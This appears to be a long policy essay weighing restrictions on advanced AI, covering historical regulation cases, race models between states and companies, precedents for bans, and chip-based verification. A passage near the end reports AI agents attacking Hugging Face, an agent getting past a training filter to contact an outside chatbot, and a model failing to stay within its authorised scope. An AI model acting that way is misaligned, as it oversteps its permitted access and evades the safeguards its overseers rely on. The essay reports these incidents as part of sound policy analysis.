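Requiring everyone's consent would rule out restricting AI as well as launching it, because sick people have not agreed to wait. Buchak's rule that people should be cautious with other people's lives favours restriction more clearly, but it has the same difficulty when delay is also dangerous, as it is for the passenger on the way to hospital. The best substitute for individual consent is probably a public decision that counts the interests of both the people put at risk and the people who would have to wait. A company that goes ahead on its own is acting without such a decision, however good its estimates are.

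### Does the objection defeat maximin?

Gardiner's condition is that gains above the guaranteed minimum matter little. On wealth, Jones's models support this more than one might expect. If γ is 3 and life without AI is already fairly good, even unlimited consumption is not worth a 3% chance of extinction. People in extreme poverty could reasonably disagree.

The condition that people care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum is much harder to meet once survival is among those gains. Under a permanent ban, that minimum includes nearly everyone now alive dying within a century. If superintelligence could prevent these deaths, people alive today would have strong reason to care about gains above the minimum. Counting future generations doesn't help the case for a permanent ban either, because they too would go without the longer lives and the vast future that advanced technology might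 make possible. Supporters of such a ban would have to argue that superintelligence is unlikely ever to bring these benefits, or that people could get most of them without it.

A temporary restriction is easier to defend, especially if medical AI stays legal. A few years' delay loses almost nothing in the view of someone who gives great weight to future generations, so it meets Gardiner's condition. But someone who cares only about people now alive can hardly call the loss small, since on the most generous assumptions about AI the delay could still mean tens of millions of lives lost. She would do better to give up maximin and argue that each year of restriction lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than about 0.75 percentage points.

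## What did early and late restrictions on other technologies cost?

Supporters of early restriction cite asbestos, which governments left on the market for about a century after the first warnings. Opponents cite medicines that reached patients late. Both sides have many examples, but these don't show how often regulators make either mistake. The studies behind the best-known examples also show less than people usually claim.

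### A century of asbestos

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) is the best-known collection of cases in which governments acted too late. It covers fourteen hazards, including radiation and the gases that damaged the ozone layer, and dates the first clear and credible warning about asbestos to 1898.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1898 | A British factory inspector reports the harmful effects of asbestos dust |
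| 1906 | A French report describes about 50 deaths among workers at an asbestos textile factory |
| 1930 | A British government study finds scarred lungs in two thirds of the longest-serving workers |
| 1931 | Britain regulates dust in asbestos factories, but not where builders and others use the material |
| 1955 | The epidemiologist Richard Doll shows that asbestos workers have a high risk of lung cancer |
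| 1960 | Researchers in South Africa link asbestos to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, even in people who only lived near the mines |
| 1999 | Britain bans asbestos, and the European Union agrees on a ban for all members by 2005 |

Dutch researchers estimated that if the Netherlands had banned asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993, it would have had about 34,000 fewer asbestos victims and saved about €19 billion. By 1965 the evidence of harm was strong, though incomplete. In 1898 the evidence was mostly inspectors' observations, nobody knew that asbestos caused cancer, and it was protecting ships and buildings from fire. Better dust control would have prevented many of the early deaths. The case supports acting before the proof is complete, but not necessarily banning something at the first suspicion.

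The European Environment Agency says such delays happen because prevention imposes immediate costs on identifiable companies, while the harm from doing nothing comes later and is spread among many people. *More or less precaution?*, a chapter in the agency's second collection (2013), reports that in virtually every case companies thought it would be profitable to go on using the harmful product. Some also controlled the evidence. Makers of leaded petrol had a near monopoly on research into its effects from 1925 until the 1970s. Governments did act promptly against a few chemicals when doctors or victims noticed a striking pattern in just four to seven cases of a very rare cancer or of low sperm counts.

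The case histories in the European Environment Agency's two volumes of *Late lessons from early warnings* can't show how often early warnings are right. The first volume took a selection of hazards and asked whether earlier action could have prevented harm, according to the introduction to the 2013 volume. Only five of the 34 cases in the two volumes describe precautionary action. Judging warnings mainly by cases where people ignored them and harm followed would make warnings seem more reliable than they are.

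### Japan without nuclear power

Japan shut down all its nuclear reactors within 14 months of the 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi. Power companies burned imported fossil fuels instead. Electricity prices rose by as much as 38%, but by only about 15% in regions that had used little or no nuclear power. *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021) used these regional differences to estimate how many deaths the higher prices caused.

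A study of 21 large Japanese cities from 2007 to 2014 compared deaths in cold months when electricity was cheap with deaths in similarly cold months when it was expensive. Households used less electricity one or two months after a price rise, mostly in winter, and more people then died in very cold weather. The estimate is at least 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014. These cities have 28% of Japan's population, so the same rate across the country would mean over 4,500 deaths.

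The paper compares this with a projected 130 deaths from the accident's radiation. An earlier version, *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), gives the comparison more prominence and concludes that the shutdown contributed to more deaths than the accident. But switching off other reactors couldn't undo the accident, so the shutdown has to be judged by the accidents it prevented, which nobody can observe. To save 4,500 lives, it would have had to prevent about 35 accidents in four years, each causing 130 radiation deaths.

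The figure of 130 also excludes the more than 2,000 deaths that local authorities have linked to the evacuation and its aftermath. If another accident would have caused that many deaths too, the shutdown would have had to prevent about two accidents in four years to prevent as many deaths as it caused. Japan had had one accident on this scale in over forty years of nuclear power, so the shutdown probably caused more deaths than it prevented during this period. The national figure is rough, though, because it is based on the assumption that people elsewhere reacted to higher prices as people in big cities did.

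The shutdown may also have killed people through the energy-saving campaigns that the government ran after the accident. *Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) compared regions and periods with different savings targets and found that the campaigns increased deaths, particularly on extremely hot days, because people used less air conditioning. The price study probably misses many of these deaths, because higher prices mostly caused deaths in the cold. But the earthquake and tsunami had damaged power plants too, so Japan would have had some shortage of electricity even if it had kept its other reactors running.

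### American drugs after 1962

Since 1962, American law has required companies to show that a new drug works, not just that it is safe, before selling it. The economist Sam Peltzman published the classic criticism of this law in 1973. He fitted a statistical model to data from the years before the law and used it to predict how many new drugs companies would have introduced without it. The model predicted about 40 a year, but companies introduced only about 16. Peltzman attributed the whole difference to the law and concluded that it harmed consumers about as much as a 5% to 10% tax on medicines.

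A comparison with a prediction can't separate the law's effects from those of other changes at the time. Companies were introducing fewer drugs even before 1962, and they may have been running out of easy discoveries. The drug thalidomide had also just caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, which probably made companies and doctors more cautious regardless of the law.

In 1978 the economists Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain, which did not yet require proof that drugs worked. They found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. If other causes affected both countries equally, the American requirement halved the productivity of research. The true effect may be larger, because Britain introduced its own safety reviews after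 thalidomide.

Some of the lost drugs would have been useless. When American regulators applied the new requirement to prove that drugs work to about 3,400 products already on sale, they judged nearly a third ineffective. Peltzman thought that doctors and patients soon gave up on drugs that didn't work, but judging by the number of ineffective products still on sale, they often kept using them. The thalidomide disaster is weak support for the requirement, because American regulators had kept thalidomide off the market under the older safety law.

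In 1992 Congress let the Food and Drug Administration charge companies fees so that it could hire more staff and review drugs faster. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that patients gained between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life from earlier access to new drugs, and lost at most about 56,000 from drugs that companies later withdrew as unsafe. This is good evidence that the reviews had been too slow, but not that regulators should stop reviewing drugs. The study also provides little evidence about drugs that companies never developed because testing them would have been too expensive.

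The best standard of proof for a drug also depends on the disease, because a dying patient has less to lose from a bad drug than a patient with a mild illness. Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat found in 2019 that the usual standard is too strict for deadly diseases with few treatments and too lenient for some milder ones.

### How much of Golden Rice's delay was regulation?

Golden Rice is genetically modified to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills many children in poor countries. In 2014 the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that India had lost about 1.4 million years of life over a decade because of the delay in introducing Golden Rice.

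"The Economic Power of the Golden Rice Opposition" compares India as it was with a hypothetical India in which farmers began growing Golden Rice soon after 2000. It models approval as an irreversible decision that the government could postpone while waiting for information. Even allowing for the value of waiting, the paper calculates that the government must have perceived costs of at least $199 million a year from approving the rice. It treats this figure as a measure of the opponents' power.

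The estimate that India lost 1.4 million life years by not having Golden Rice assumes that the rice was ready. But the first version contained little beta-carotene, and researchers didn't announce a much richer one until 2005. In later field trials, Golden Rice yielded less than local varieties. The researchers Glenn Stone and Dominic Glover argue that these breeding problems delayed Golden Rice more than its opponents did. Supporters answer that breeders would have solved the problems sooner if regulations had not made field trials slow and expensive. Both explanations are probably partly right, so restriction caused only a share of the loss. That share has grown since the rice became ready for farmers. The Philippines approved it for planting in 2021, but a court revoked the permit in 2024.

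### Italy without ChatGPT

The closest precedent for a restriction on AI is Italy's block on ChatGPT, which the country's data protection authority imposed on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns and lifted later that month. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) studied over 36,000 users of GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. It compared Italian users with Austrian, French and Spanish users over four working days in the week before the block and four in the week after.

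They found no significant change in how often Italian programmers produced something. Programmers were about a third less likely to resolve a reported problem, a fairly routine task, on a given day. But less experienced users did better without ChatGPT. On the first two working days, they were about 10% more likely to produce something, and project owners accepted a larger share of their proposed changes. One possible reason is that beginners don't notice ChatGPT's mistakes. In other research they cite, ChatGPT gave wrong answers to 52% of 517 programming questions, and users overlooked the mistakes 39% of the time.

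*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the first version of the study, gave a very different impression. It reported that the output of Italian developers fell by about 50% in the first two working days after the block and then recovered. This result came from about 8,000 users, all of whom listed a company or other organisation on their profile. It measured output by releases of finished software, which are rare. On an average day only 2.4% of these users released anything, and the block lowered that by 1.2 percentage points. Their total activity didn't change significantly. The newer version replaces this one, but the early figure shows how much such a result can depend on what researchers choose to count.

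Neither version can show what a serious restriction on AI would cost. The block removed one chatbot for a few weeks, many people got around it, and programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, Claude and Bard. A few days is too short for companies to change how they work. The AI systems of 2023 could do much less than today's, so losing access now would probably hurt more. The study also doesn't measure any gain in privacy, which was the reason for the block.

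### Are false alarms rare?

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner examined 88 cases in which critics of precaution claimed that governments had regulated a minor or imaginary danger. Only four proved to be false alarms, according to The Nature Institute. An earlier paper by the same researchers and a colleague names four false alarms: a disease of American maize, the 1976 swine flu, the sweetener saccharin, and the effect of irradiated food on consumers. In many of the other cases, the danger was real, scientists still disagreed about it, or governments had never regulated it.

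In his historical argument for precaution, Steel similarly finds that long delays in regulation have been much more common than hasty, expensive rules, and that many supposed cases of excessive regulation involved little or none. This fits his description of the typical case, in which an influential party stands to gain soon while the harm is uncertain or far away. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this record as a kind of inductive evidence that people should change how they regulate risk.

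The evidence is weaker than it looks because the 88 cases are the ones that critics happened to complain about, not a sample of all precautionary rules. Four out of 88 is therefore not the rate at which precaution fails. Showing that a danger was real also doesn't show that a rule against it was justified. Radiation is dangerous, but Japan's shutdown probably did more harm than good. And once a government bans a substance, researchers may lose the chance to find out whether it was harmless, so some false alarms will permanently remain listed as unsettled.

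Even if regulators have missed real dangers far more often than they have raised false alarms, it doesn't follow that they should act on more warnings. Suppose they receive 1,000 warnings, of which 100 are true. They act on 40, and half of those are true. They have then raised 20 false alarms and missed 80 real dangers, so they seem far too relaxed. But if they acted on every warning, they would prevent the 80 misses and raise 880 more false alarms. That would be worthwhile only if missing a danger did more than 11 times as much harm as a false alarm. To know whether regulators should be more cautious, we need to know what share of the warnings they now ignore are true, and we can't learn that from either collection of cases.

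### Lives and inventions that leave no trace

The people a restriction saves are just as hard to identify as the people it harms, whom opponents of restriction often call invisible. Peltzman could estimate how many drugs were missing, but nobody can say which drugs they were or name a patient who would have taken one.

| | The technology would have been harmful | The technology would have been harmless |
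|---|---|---|
| Government restricts it | People stay well and don't know that they were in danger | People go without benefits they never knew about |
| Government leaves it alone | Doctors can count the victims | People enjoy the benefits and forget the warning |

When a technology is restricted, people can't directly observe the harms they avoided or the benefits they lost. Americans know what harm they avoided by keeping thalidomide off the market only because other countries sold it. The most informative studies therefore compare places that had different restrictions, such as the United States and Britain, or Italy and its neighbours. If every country restricted AI in the same way, researchers would have no such comparison and would find it very hard to tell afterwards whether the restriction had been a mistake.

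### What carries over to machines?

The reasons for the delay over asbestos apply fairly well to AI. Companies profit from their systems now, they control much of the evidence about them, and most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. The Japanese case shows that how much people lose from a restriction depends on what they use instead. Under a ban on superintelligence, they would use the AI systems that stay legal.

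These estimates are a poor basis for predicting the losses from restricting machine capability. Golden Rice addresses only vitamin A deficiency, and gas plants can replace the electricity from a reactor. More capable machines might bring benefits in nearly every field at once, so the losses from restricting them could be much larger than in any of these cases.

The difference in harm is even greater. Asbestos killed people for a century, but governments could still ban it. None of these technologies was supposed to threaten everyone at once, so regulators who acted too late could at least protect the next generation. After a permanent loss of control over machines, it might be impossible to restrict them. A miss could then easily be more than 11 times as bad as a false alarm, but this follows from how bad the outcome would be, and the history of chemicals and drugs provides no further evidence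 for it.

That history also can't show that such a catastrophe is unlikely. If an earlier technology had killed everyone, nobody would be here to study it, so any record we can study will contain no human extinction, whether the past risk was small or large. But the record also contains no correct warning of such a catastrophe. The inspectors of 1898 could see asbestos dust harming workers, whereas people who warn about superintelligence are worried about a machine that doesn't exist yet. The attack on Hugging Face is somewhat closer to the asbestos case, because an existing system did damage.

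## Would states and companies keep to a restriction?

Critics who say that nobody could enforce a restriction on AI are claiming both that states and companies wouldn't want to comply and that inspectors couldn't catch the ones that cheated. Either claim could be true without the other. Drivers keep to the correct side of the road even when no police are watching, because they gain nothing by breaking the rule, while people who gain by evading tax need watching. If every country wanted to hold back as long as the others did, inspectors would mainly have to reassure them, but if each wanted to cheat, inspectors would have to find the cheats and governments would have to deter them.

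### Two kinds of race

Butler's professor thought that anyone who neglected machines would fall behind his rivals. Game theorists call this kind of situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither defected. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, work out when a race between two countries takes this form. Each country either develops artificial general intelligence at a careful pace or accelerates by spending less on safety. In their model, one of the countries is certain to build it, and the first to do so gets a payoff of A while the other gets B. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of coming first, but if only one accelerates, the careful country's chance drops to x. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs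 fall by c, which represents the danger of a disaster.

Suppose A is 100, B is 20, x is 25% and c is 10. Each cell below gives Country 1's expected payoff, then Country 2's.

| | Country 2 restrains itself | Country 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 restrains itself | 60, 60 | 30, 70 |
| Country 1 races | 70, 30 | 50, 50 |

Country 1 does better by racing whatever Country 2 does. It gets 70 rather than 60 if Country 2 restrains itself, and 50 rather than 30 if Country 2 races. Country 2 reasons the same way, so both race and get 50 each, when they could have had 60 each by restraining themselves.

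Now suppose that both countries think racing is more dangerous, so that c is 30.

| | Country 2 restrains itself | Country 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 restrains itself | 60, 60 | 10, 50 |
| Country 1 races | 50, 10 | 30, 30 |

This is a stag hunt, named after a story in which hunters catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any one of them can leave and catch a hare. Country 1 now prefers restraint if it expects restraint from Country 2, but still races if it expects Country 2 to race. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, so which one results depends a lot on trust.

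The two tables differ only in how dangerous the countries believe racing to be. The race becomes a stag hunt when c exceeds (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is 20 here. If each country would lose 200 in a disaster, this threshold corresponds to a 10% chance of disaster, and both countries must believe the chance is higher than that. If Country 1 puts the chance at 15% and Country 2 puts it at 5%, Country 2 races whatever Country 1 does, and Country 1 therefore races too. In this model a disaster is just as likely when one country races as when both do, so a country that holds back alone is no safer than if it had raced.

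A 2026 blog post, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, considers a total ban on building superintelligence. If the benefit of winning is W and the harm from disaster is D, mutual restraint is stable once the chance of disaster exceeds W/(W + D). Someone who thinks disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good would keep to the ban at any risk above 10%. If they think it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%.

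The formula leaves out how bad it would be to lose to the rival. If the rival is keeping to the ban, a country thinking of breaking it has nobody to lose to, so it weighs only the prize against the danger. Fear of losing matters once the country suspects the rival of cheating. But a ban also makes cheating more tempting in one way, because a country that cheated alone would have no competition.

One reader of the post replied that leaders may value winning much more than this, because they hope superintelligence will save them from dying of old age. With Bostrom's estimates of life expectancy, the threshold rises to 97%, so a leader who thought this way would break a ban at almost any level of danger.

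Countries also choose repeatedly whether to race, which makes cooperation easier while general intelligence is still far off. Abraham and colleagues consider two countries that each promise to restrain themselves until the other races, and then to race from then on. Take the values in the first table, and suppose a country gains 2 more a year from AI when both restrain themselves than when both race, and 3 more in a year when it alone races. If there is a 10% chance each year that someone builds general intelligence, a country loses by cheating, because it gives up many years of those gains. If the chance is 80%, it benefits from cheating. An agreement that holds for years could therefore break down when general intelligence is close and the agreement matters most.

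### Cutting corners to come first

Developers can also choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the first well-known model of that choice. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each picks a safety level s between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. Capabilities are uniformly distributed between 0 and μ, so when μ is small, cutting corners affects who wins more than skill does.

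If nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, each team settles on

s = μ / (e × n)

or complete safety if that comes to more than 1. With μ and e both at 1, two teams accept a 50% chance of disaster, and five teams accept 80%. If the enmity between two teams falls by half, they take no risk at all.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know each other's capability. For two teams at full enmity, this knowledge raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%, because the leader cuts safety when the other team is close behind. This complicates the design of a restriction, since inspectors who check that a rival is complying may also reveal how close it is. Armstrong and colleagues also recognise that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

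The teams in this model can't decide to stop. At full enmity, they also consider a disaster no worse than a rival's victory. At lower enmity, they consider it worse, but never by more than the value they place on their own success. People who think human extinction would be much worse than coming second would take fewer risks than these teams do.

### When would a moratorium serve a state's own interest?

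*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose whether to race to superintelligence or pause. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. A state that pauses and wins has no chance of causing one, but pausing makes it less likely to win. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Both states lose C in a catastrophe, and C can be much larger than 1. σ measures how much chance, rather than skill and resources, decides the winner.

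For two evenly matched states, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1, the paper's formulas give these results.

| How bad a catastrophe is, compared with how good a safe win is | What each state should do |
|---|---|
| Less than 1.6 times | Race, whatever the other does |
| Between 1.6 and 8.9 times | Pause if it expects the other to pause, and race if not |
| More than 8.9 times | Pause, whatever the other does |

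The top row includes the prisoner's dilemma, and the middle row is a stag hunt. A state can have reason to pause alone here because the danger depends on who wins, and a state that pauses still has some chance of winning safely. If the winner's advantage is smaller, with W at 0.7, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

A state with a large lead gives up little by pausing, but its lead doesn't persuade others to pause too. Suppose that one state would win 95% of the time if both raced or both paused. This leader does better by pausing, whatever its rival does. But if the leader pauses, the weaker state can raise its chance of winning from 5% to 19% by racing. It will race unless it thinks a catastrophe is at least 3.9 times as bad as winning is good.

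These thresholds seem to favor a moratorium, since many people would say that extinction is more than nine times as bad as winning is good. But the model makes a pause look better than a real one might be, because it assumes that after both states pause, one of them always builds a perfectly safe superintelligence. If pausing reduced the risk only from 15% to 5%, and slowed a state down just as much, the lower threshold would rise from 1.6 to about 2.7. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas the two states' chances of winning always add up to one, so one of them always builds it. They also acknowledge that they treat each state as a single decision-maker choosing once, although American politicians have to think about the next election.

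The paper's evidence that governments are coming to fear a catastrophe more is weaker than its mathematics. The evidence consists of open letters, opinion polls, an executive order that President Biden signed in 2023, and the international summits and safety institutes that followed. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A poll of Americans also doesn't measure what value of C their president would accept. The paper is a preprint, and two of its seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. The paper establishes that a moratorium could be in a state's own interest, but not that any government now believes this.

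Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence imply that each state should prefer that nobody build it. People who want to race expect the first state with superintelligence to gain a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers. If they are right, a rival that learns of the project has a reason to attack its data centres and chip factories before it is finished. A system that could defeat any army would also threaten the state that built it if people lost control. Even if they kept control, the few who commanded it could overpower their own country's democratic institutions.

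This is a good reply to anyone who accepts the military premise, but it won't persuade a government that expects AI to spread gradually through the economy, as electricity did. Katzke and Futerman report that most American politicians just want to keep a general technological lead over China. Those politicians may not see AI as a source of decisive advantage or mortal danger, and they can support fast development for ordinary commercial reasons.

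### What if only the careful stop?

A country or company that holds back alone may lose its lead to a less careful rival. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, reports the blogger Scott Alexander's worry that campaigners would mostly slow down the United States and the friendliest, most careful companies, and "the reckless ones will get there first". According to Roussel and colleagues, the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, made the same complaint about the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, pointing out that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced plans for superintelligence soon afterwards.

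Even some supporters of a halt accept much of this. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who work with Barnett at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They think that if both countries paused, somebody else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years, unless the two countries enforced the pause worldwide.

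One-sided restraint isn't always harmful, though. Suppose a careful company and a reckless one are equally likely to win, and the chance of disaster is 10% if the careful one wins and 20% if the reckless one does. The overall risk is 15%. If the careful company drops out and the reckless one doesn't slow down, the risk rises to 20%. But with no close rival, the reckless company might slow down enough to bring its own risk below 15%, as it would in Armstrong's model, and the overall risk would then fall. If several other companies are also close behind, however, the reckless company faces nearly as much pressure as before, and a single withdrawal achieves little.

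Grace, who runs surveys of AI researchers, doubts that an arms race is the right comparison. She wrote in TIME in 2023 that one side can win an ordinary arms race by getting ahead, but with AI the winner may be the AI itself. She compares this to a crowd standing on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. One person considers sprinting because Bob might do it anyway and he expects to be more careful than Bob, but his extra care won't matter if he breaks the ice.

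The analogy is a good argument against starting the sprint, but it is less help to someone who can already see Bob running. Grace also points out that researchers and investors who want fame and money may care a great deal about which company wins, which hardly matters to most other people. Companies could therefore be in a prisoner's dilemma even if their countries are in a stag hunt, and a government that wanted restraint would have to impose it on companies that didn't.

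### Will somebody build it eventually?

A more sweeping objection is that all restraint is futile in the end. Bostrom's technology completion conjecture is that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. *Differential Technology Development* gives the example of a mechanical calculator that Charles Babbage designed in the 1820s. Engineers built most of it in 1991.

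The example also shows that the conjecture implies little about any particular decade. Babbage's machine was not completed for about 170 years, although his contemporaries could probably have made the parts accurately enough. A restriction on superintelligence that lasted half as long would be consistent with the conjecture and would give safety researchers 85 years to work. The conjecture is a better objection to a permanent ban, which has to hold against every small group that might ever want to break it.

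Grace replies that people make real choices about technology and that the economic forces behind it are weaker than they look. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though infections were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Grace also questions whether an AI that would destroy its makers is valuable, and compares building one to eating sand, which people avoid without a treaty because nearly everyone knows it is a bad idea.

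The comparison with sand works only if people agree about the danger. Many developers expect superintelligence to make them rich, and a single company that disagreed about the danger could build it. Grace's list of slowed technologies also includes nuclear energy and fracking, which many countries use. But she is right that people often dismiss as useless any restriction that can't last forever, and a delay of ten or twenty years could be very valuable.

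### What made past restrictions easy to keep?

Sandberg reviews many bans and finds that none was completely effective. Bans tend to work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, few people want it, and one authority makes the decisions. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and in secret, they stand to gain a lot from it, and many parties are involved. In the 1990s, for example, the American government tried to stop advanced encryption from spreading abroad, but people could easily copy the code and send it over the internet.

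Biologists have kept to a voluntary restriction on their own research. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, because the results might cause disease. Scientists did so until February 1975, when about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with safety rules. Complying was easy because the moratorium covered only a few kinds of experiment and lasted about seven months, no company was yet selling anything made this way, and most of the researchers depended on public money and on each other's good opinion. But in the same years the Soviet Union, which had signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons, began using genetic engineering to develop them in a secret military program.

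Human cloning was even easier to give up. After British scientists announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, many countries banned it, and nobody is known to have cloned a person. Sandberg attributes this simply to a lack of demand. The method was also very unreliable, since Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts.

Heritable genome editing, which changes genes that a child will pass on to its descendants, is closer to the AI case. In 2015 an international summit of scientists declared that it would be irresponsible to use it to make babies until researchers had resolved the safety problems and there was broad agreement in society. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence has almost the same two conditions. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls, and a Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison.

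His breach shows that a norm without inspections can't stop one determined researcher with a small laboratory. But other countries did not rush to copy him, although Grace notes that editing could in principle make a country more competitive. Most couples at risk of passing on a disease can have their embryos tested instead, and a country would wait decades for any advantage from editing. The rule survived because the breach was small. If the first violation of a ban on superintelligence ended in loss of control, it would be too late to repair the ban.

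Compliance with the Montreal Protocol of 1987 looked much more expensive. It required countries to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that damage the ozone layer and that companies used in refrigerators and spray cans all over the world. Every country eventually joined, and they have eliminated almost 99% of the substances it controls. Several things brought the price down:

- A few large chemical companies made most of the gases, and they could sell substitutes.
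- American officials calculated that cutting CFCs would benefit the United States even if no other country did so, because of the skin cancers it would prevent.
- Members restricted trade in the gases with countries that stayed out, so staying out became costly.
- Richer countries paid poorer ones to switch and gave them more time.

Some factories still cheated. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas had been rising for years, and traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions fell after that.

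| Restriction | What made compliance cheap | What made it dear | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA moratorium | Short and narrow, with no products yet | Delay to exciting research | Yes, among civilian scientists |
| Human cloning | Hardly anyone wanted it | Very little | Yes, as far as anyone knows |
| Heritable genome editing | Embryo testing was available | Fame for whoever did it first | Mostly, with a known breach in 2018 |
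| Montreal Protocol | Substitutes, payments and trade rules | Large existing industries | Mostly, with some illegal production |

Advanced AI meets only some of the conditions for a successful restriction. Training the most capable models takes huge clusters of chips that few companies can afford. But demand is enormous, and Abraham and colleagues cite estimates that AI could eventually be worth $17.1 trillion to $25.6 trillion a year to the world economy. The Montreal Protocol is the most useful precedent because its members made it expensive to stay out of the treaty and cheaper to comply, rather than relying on goodwill. Governments could similarly give countries that restrict superintelligence better access to chips and permitted AI systems, though it would be harder to offer them a substitute for military power.

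### What AI companies have done

Competition can weaken a company's promise to restrain itself, as happened at Anthropic. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. It dropped this pledge in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead. One would expect the same of a player in a stag hunt who doubts that the others will cooperate. The new policy therefore doesn't require a pause in a close race, when companies are most tempted to neglect safety.

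Yet both Anthropic and OpenAI stopped some of their work later that year while their rivals carried on. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI suspended some training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, one of OpenAI's agents got past a filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then announced a broader pause, covering other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models, until it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

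These pauses are evidence that a company will sometimes slow down even when others don't. Still, most were small sacrifices compared with a moratorium. Each company decided for itself what to stop and when to start again, and most of the interruptions lasted only weeks. A company whose agents break into other people's computers also has selfish reasons to stop them, such as avoiding lawsuits, investigations and angry customers. Shelving a finished model was a bigger sacrifice, because competitors could win the customers it would have attracted. None of these episodes tested whether a company would hold back for a year or more over a danger that had not yet caused damage.

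### What governments have done

The American government has so far refused to slow AI down. In late September 2026 Trump vowed never to "stifle" it and said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". On 29 September he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord, under which the companies are to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee for safety. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. It doesn't limit capability either, so the companies could keep all its terms and still develop AI as fast as before. Auditors could make a later restriction easier to keep if rivals trusted their reports.

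Leaders in Washington and Beijing have at least begun to talk about the danger. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* mentions a speech in which Xi Jinping referred to the risk of losing control of AI, but cautions that outsiders can't easily tell how much that means. After Trump and Xi met in September, the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange planned by November. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

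In the game that Abraham and colleagues describe, two countries can escape the prisoner's dilemma only if both believe that the dangers of racing outweigh its benefits, and each knows that the other believes this too. A channel for reporting incidents could help them reach that shared belief, because both governments would see the same failures. But in September neither government promised to slow anything down.

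## Could breaches of a restriction be detected and stopped?

Governments are unlikely to restrain AI for long unless they can tell whether their rivals are doing the same. Most proposals for verifying that parties are keeping an agreement would monitor computing power, because inspectors can count chips, while even developers can't reliably predict how capable a model will be.

### Why chips?

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which cost tens of thousands of dollars each. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, draws 700 watts, so a data centre with 100,000 of them needs 70 megawatts before cooling. That requires substations and power lines that satellites can photograph.

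Scher and colleagues point out that few companies can make these chips. Nvidia designs the vast majority, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures about 90% of the most advanced processors. Only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print their finest circuits. This supply chain would be hard to copy in secret, though China is openly developing its own.

Regulators usually state a compute threshold as a number of operations (single additions or multiplications). The European Union's AI Act already has one, and a developer who crosses it takes on extra duties but doesn't have to stop.

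### What the 2025 draft agreement would require

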